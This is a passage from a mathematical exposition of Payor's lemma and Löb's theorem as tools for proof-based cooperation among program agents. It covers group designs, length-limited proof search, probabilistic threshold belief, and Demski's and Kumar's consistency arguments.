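The proof for three members is longer than Critch's and needs internal necessitation, but the members' safety doesn't depend on Löb's theorem if they cooperate *only* when their conditions hold. In that case, the earlier argument for A→□B works with B∧C in place of B, so A cooperates only if PA proves that both of the others do.

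In Payor's other design, the whole group trusts a leader or shared process, X, to do the checking. Each member cooperates if □X, and X activates exactly when it verifies that its provable activation would make everyone cooperate: X↔□(□X→A∧B∧C). The members' rules give □X→A∧B∧C. By necessitation, this implication is provable, so X activates. This argument proves X in PA, so □X holds and everyone cooperates.

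Payor called this the cleanest way he knew to handle a group, but he did not always prefer it. If the process checks badly or someone manipulates it, every member who relies on it goes wrong at once. Members who check for themselves have to do more work but don't have to trust a central verifier. Payor suggested a mixture for real groups, in which a few leaders whose reasoning others can follow make the decision, while members build trust in one another and warn the group if they can't verify something important.

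### A cheaper alternative to nested simulation

Critch put the lemma to a more speculative use in an essay of 3 March 2023 about what he calls acausal normalcy. The essay concerns civilizations that cannot communicate but might still reach an agreement by reasoning about each other. In stories about such agreements, one civilization usually simulates another, which simulates the first in turn, and so on. Critch argues that writing a proof or argument about each other would take much less computation, because a finite argument can refer to itself without an endless series of simulations. He cites constructions based on Löb's theorem as one way to do this and Payor's lemma as a simpler and more efficient one.

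Critch then extends the pattern from trades to moral norms. Someone might consider the policy "reflect on whether x should be a norm, and support x if it checks out", and support x if that policy checks out. Critch claims that this reasoning terminates, just as the lemma gets from its premise to x in six lines, and that moral philosophers already reason in roughly this way. The comparison is informal, because the lemma applies only where a system proves □(□x→x)→x, and the essay does not specify a formal system in which a norm would meet that condition.

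## Limited proof search and probabilistic belief

The programs described so far search through proofs of any length, which no real program can do. Payor acknowledges in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* that this makes the model less realistic, because agents have limited time to reason about each other. Let □_k x mean that x has a proof of at most k characters.

### Löb's theorem with a length limit

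Critch adapted Löb's theorem to limited proof search seven years before he published Payor's lemma. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, studies FairBot_k, a FairBot that searches only proofs of at most k characters. Two copies of FairBot_k cooperate with each other if k is large enough, although it seems that each should search up to its limit, find no proof and defect. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two copies would do, and every one of them either expected defection or gave an invalid argument for cooperation.

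The proof uses a bounded version of Löb's theorem. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k, such as "two copies of FairBot_k cooperate", and let f(k) be a limit on proof length that grows with k. If the formal system proves □_f(k) p(k)→p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for all sufficiently large k.

The limit f(k) must grow fast enough to allow for the characters used in reasoning about proofs. Writing down k takes about log k characters, and combining a proof of a→b with a proof of a adds a constant number. Proving that a proof of a given length exists takes additional characters, and Critch expects their number to be at most proportional to that length in practical theorem provers. If so, f(k) only has to grow faster than log k, which FairBot_k's own limit, k, easily does.

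Critch extends the result to pairs of different programs, provided that each program's limit grows with the length of its opponent's code. A journal version appeared in 2019 as *A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem*. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) uses Lean to formalize game theory with limited proof search.

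Nobody knows how large k has to be. In September 2026, Levine listed a related open problem, which asks how long the shortest proof of x can be, given a k-character proof of □x→x. A polynomial bound with explicit constants would turn Critch's "large enough" into a specific length limit. Levine also notes that one step of Critch's argument remains to be filled in. The argument replaces one length limit with a larger one, so the formal system itself must prove that the second limit is larger for all large k. Levine asks for a proof of this for a specific system, followed by an explicit value of k above which two FairBots cooperate.

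### Payor's lemma with a length limit

When a reader asked in 2023 what the lemma meant for this work, Critch conjectured that if there is a short proof that x is equivalent to "there is a long proof that a short proof of x would make x true", then x has a proof of medium length. He had not yet worked out the lengths. LessWrong's list of posts on the lemma, last edited in May 2026, contains seven posts, none devoted to a bounded version.

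Critch's 2016 rules for bounded proofs are nevertheless enough to derive one. The derivation below is not Critch's. Let f be the shorter limit and g the longer one, both depending on k, and let x be a statement about k. Suppose the system proves □_g(□_f x→x)→x for every k. Then, for all sufficiently large k:

1. ⊢□_f x→□_g(□_f x→x). The tautology x→(□_f x→x) turns any proof of x into a proof of □_f x→x, at a cost of some multiple of log k characters. The system must be able to prove that g exceeds f by at least this much.
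2. ⊢□_f x→x, from line 1 and the assumption.
3. ⊢□_g(□_f x→x). The proof of line 2 has a fixed length, apart from the characters needed to write k, so it fits within g once k is large.
4. ⊢x, from line 3 and the assumption.

The outer limit has to be larger than the inner one, as in Critch's conjecture. Unlike this derivation, Critch's bounded Löb theorem also has to account for internal necessitation, the step from "a proof exists" to "there is a proof that it exists".

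Payor proposed a program for the same setting. For each limit i from 1 to k in turn, it looks for a proof of at most i characters that "if my cooperation has a proof of at most i+C characters, my opponent cooperates", where C is a constant. The idea is that once the program has found such a proof, a proof that it cooperates should be only slightly longer. Payor claimed, without proof, that two such programs cooperate if both their limits are large enough and otherwise both defect. He also claimed that the program can cooperate with a length-limited FairBot.

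The program's safety depends on C. If a proof that the program cooperates needs more than i+C characters, the condition in the statement may be false. If it is, the statement is true whatever the opponent does, and a defector could exploit the program. Critch's estimate of how many characters it takes to reason about proofs suggests replacing i+C with a multiple of i.

### Why Löb's theorem fails for degrees of belief

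A proof search with a length limit either finds a proof or doesn't, but as Levine points out, an agent facing an unfamiliar program may need a degree of confidence about what that program will do before any proof is available. The simplest way to adapt □ to probabilities is to fix a number c between 0 and 1, such as 0.9, and let B(x) be the sentence "x has probability above c". This is threshold belief, which Demski calls p-belief, after a standard term.

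Löb's theorem fails for threshold belief. Suppose an agent gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.1 and knows that it does. If the threshold c is 0.9, "I believe it will rain" is false, so the implication "if I believe it will rain, it will rain" is true, and the agent can be certain of it while still thinking rain unlikely. This can't happen in PA, because a consistent PA never proves that a sentence is unprovable, whereas an agent can know that it doesn't believe something.

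Demski sees an advantage and a disadvantage in using probabilistic belief. An agent can trust its own probabilities without having to believe everything it trusts itself about, but cooperation that depends on Löb's theorem doesn't carry over directly.

Löb's proof also relies on distributivity, the step from B(a→b) and B(a) to B(b), and probabilities weaken this step. Consider three possibilities:

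| Possibility | Probability | a | b | a→b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.82 | true | true | true |
| 2 | 0.09 | true | false | false |
| 3 | 0.09 | false | false | true |

Here a and a→b each have probability 0.91, which is above the threshold, but b has only 0.82. In general, if a and a→b both have probability above c, it follows only that b has probability above 2c−1. With a threshold of 0.9, b is guaranteed only a probability above 0.8, and a second step of the same kind lowers that bound to 0.7.

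Monotonicity holds without lowering the probability threshold for belief. If the system has proved a→b, then b is true in every case in which a is true, so b is at least as probable as a. If a's probability is above the threshold, b's is too.

### Demski's probabilistic lemma

Demski's March 2023 proof uses a formal system that can talk about its own probabilities. The term p(a) stands for the probability of the sentence a, and p obeys two axioms:

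- If ⊢a, then ⊢p(a)=1.
- If ⊢a→b, then ⊢p(a)≤p(b).

The first gives necessitation for B, since 1 is above any threshold c, and the second gives monotonicity. Payor's lemma therefore holds for B, so if ⊢B(B(x)→x)→x, then ⊢x.

The proof is Payor's six-line proof with B in place of □. Line 2, ⊢B(x)→B(B(x)→x), needs only monotonicity, because x implies B(x)→x, so B(x)→x is at least as probable as x.

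### Are the axioms consistent?

Demski did not regard this as a finished result, because the axioms might conflict once sentences can refer to their own probabilities. An example is the sentence λ, which is equivalent to "λ has probability below 0.5". The two axioms alone are consistent, since p could give every sentence probability 1, but then contradictions would be certain too, so Demski suggests adding two more: if ⊢¬a, then ⊢p(a)=0, and ⊢p(a)+p(b)=p(a∧b)+p(a∨b). A comparable logic, discussed below, is known to be consistent even with sentences like λ, but its consistency proof covers an agent's knowledge of its probabilities, and Demski needs the agent to know the rules those probabilities follow.

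An argument that is not in Demski's post shows that all four axioms are consistent together. Build a series of models in stages. Every stage has the ordinary natural numbers, and the stages differ only in the values of p. At stage 0, p can have any values. At each later stage, p(a) is 1 if a was true at the stage before, and 0 if it was false. Every theorem is then true from some stage on:

- The axioms of arithmetic are true at every stage, and the addition axiom is true from stage 1.
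- If a is true from stage n on, p(a)=1 is true from stage n+1 on. The rules for p(a)≤p(b) and p(a)=0 work the same way.
- Ordinary logical steps lead from truths at a stage to truths at that stage.

A proof has finitely many steps, so its conclusion is true from some stage onward. No contradiction is true at any stage, so the system proves none. λ alternates between true and false from stage to stage, so the system proves neither λ nor its negation. Logicians have long used similar series of models to study theories of truth.

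Probabilities of only 0 and 1 represent uncertainty poorly, but the argument also works with several possible worlds at each stage. Suppose each stage has two worlds, one with weight 0.3 where it rains and one with weight 0.7 where it stays dry. If p(a) is the total weight of the worlds where a was true at the previous stage, then rain has probability 0.3 from stage 1 on.

The stages also show how the two kinds of cooperation differ. Let x be the Payor-style sentence, equivalent to B(B(x)→x). The table uses the simple version with one world and starts from the least favourable values of p:

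| Stage | p(x) | p(B(x)→x) | Is x true? | Is B(x)→x true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | No | No |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes |

From stage 2 on, x stays true. Let y be the FairBot sentence, which is equivalent to B(y). Then y is true at every stage if p(y) starts at 1, and false at every stage if p(y) starts at 0. Demski's system therefore proves B(y)→y but not y, so Löb's theorem fails in it. In this one-world version, distributivity holds from stage 1, but internal necessitation fails because, after the series starts, p(B(λ)) is 0 whenever p(λ) is 1.

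### Kumar's construction

In November 2023, Kumar also tried to support the lemma by deriving its rules in a probabilistic logic, known to be consistent, that Christiano proposed in 2012. In that logic, a function P gives each sentence a probability, and a symbol p in the language represents P. A reflection principle links the two: if P(x) lies strictly between a and b, then P gives probability 1 to the sentence a<p(x)<b. P therefore gives probability 1 to true statements that bound its own values to any desired precision, but not necessarily to statements of their exact values.

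Kumar assumes that the system proves a sentence exactly when P gives it probability 1. Necessitation then follows from the reflection principle. For monotonicity, Kumar considers two cases. If P(x) is at most c, then B(x) is false, so B(x)→B(y) is true. If P(x) is above c, then P(y) is too, and P gives B(y) probability 1.

A commenter objected that certainty is not the same as provability. Let L be the sentence "L has probability below 1". If P(L) were 0.7, P would assign probability 1 to the statement that p(L) is below 0.8. It would therefore assign probability 1 to L itself, which contradicts P(L) being 0.7. The same argument rules out every other value below 1. So P(L) is 1, which makes L false, and a sound system can't prove L.

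Kumar's first case also fails when P(x) is exactly c. Suppose c is 0.9 and x is the sentence "x has probability at most 0.9". If P(x) were above 0.9, P would have to assign x probability 0, and if P(x) were below 0.9, P would have to assign x probability 1. Both are contradictions, so P(x) must be exactly 0.9. B(x) is the negation of x, so P assigns it probability 0.1, but Kumar's argument needs that probability to be 0.

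Most of the result can be saved by replacing provability with certainty throughout, although Kumar does not do this. Suppose P is certain of B(B(x)→x)→x. P(B(x)→x) is at least P(x), which leaves three cases:

- If P(B(x)→x) is above c, P is certain of B(B(x)→x), and so of x.
- If P(x) is below c, P is certain that B(x) is false. It is then certain of B(x)→x, which leads back to the first case.
- Otherwise P(x) and P(B(x)→x) are both exactly c. P would then have to give probability 1−c to the possibility that p(x) is above the threshold while p(B(x)→x) is not. This can't happen if P is also certain that p(x)≤p(B(x)→x).

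The repair therefore requires P to be certain that its own probabilities obey at least this instance of monotonicity, which is the kind of self-knowledge that concerned Demski. In October 2024 Kumar added a note calling the post's framing "somewhat confused" and asking readers not to take it literally, while standing by some of its intuitions.

Kumar's application to groups works equally well with Christiano's logic or Demski's axioms. It gives each agent its own threshold. Suppose three agents have thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and let E be "everyone cooperates". Each agent considers the sentence "if E has probability above 0.9, then E", and cooperates if that sentence's probability is above the agent's own threshold. A probability above 0.9 satisfies all three, so the premise of the lemma holds with c at 0.9, and all three cooperate. In general, the sentence's probability has to exceed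 the threshold of the most cautious agent for everyone to cooperate. The formulas use the same probabilities for all three agents, so the agents differ only in caution. Kumar concedes that no program could compute P.

### Agents that sometimes fail

Another commenter on Kumar's post asked what happens if an agent whose condition is met cooperates only with high probability. Suppose each of three agents then cooperates with probability above 0.9. Each fails with probability below 0.1, so the chance that at least one fails is below 0.3, and the probability of E is above 0.7, however the failures are related. If the failures were independent, this lower bound would be about 0.73.

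The agents now consider whether the group would reach this level of joint cooperation. Let x be the sentence "E has probability above 0.7". Each agent's condition is that B(x)→x has probability above its own threshold, and c is again the highest of these thresholds. If B(B(x)→x) holds, all three conditions are met, so each agent cooperates with probability above 0.9, and x follows. The lemma therefore gives ⊢x.

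The guarantee shrinks quickly as groups grow. Three agents need a reliability of at least two thirds for the argument to guarantee anything, and ten agents at 0.9 get no guarantee. The commenter also pointed out that the system proves that E has probability above 0.7, not that E is true. The agents can therefore expect to cooperate at that rate only if their probabilities are accurate.

### From a fixed rule to a decision procedure

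In the November 2025 comparison, Demski explains that a probabilistic version would be useful because it might remove the sensitivity to proof strength that makes PrudentBot's cooperation with its copy depend on the choice between PA and PA+1. Nobody has yet shown that a method based on Payor's lemma does this.

So far, the lemma has produced rules only for particular games. Critch's agents, for example, need to know in advance which action counts as cooperation. But Löb's theorem fits a general procedure in which an agent searches for what provably follows if it takes each available action, then takes the action with the best provable consequence. In Demski's terms, this procedure makes belief in a good outcome sufficient to bring it about. A procedure based on Payor's lemma would make trust sufficient, where trust is the belief that one's belief in the outcome would be accurate.

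Demski sketched such a procedure by analogy. When □ means provability, it is closely related to the one based on Löb's theorem, but that relationship depends on Löb's theorem and does not hold for probabilities. Demski could not say what the procedure should be in the probabilistic case, and doubted that the analogy was the right one. It did not seem to generalize Critch's rule, and Demski saw no way to generalize the rule without telling the agent something about the other agents in advance.
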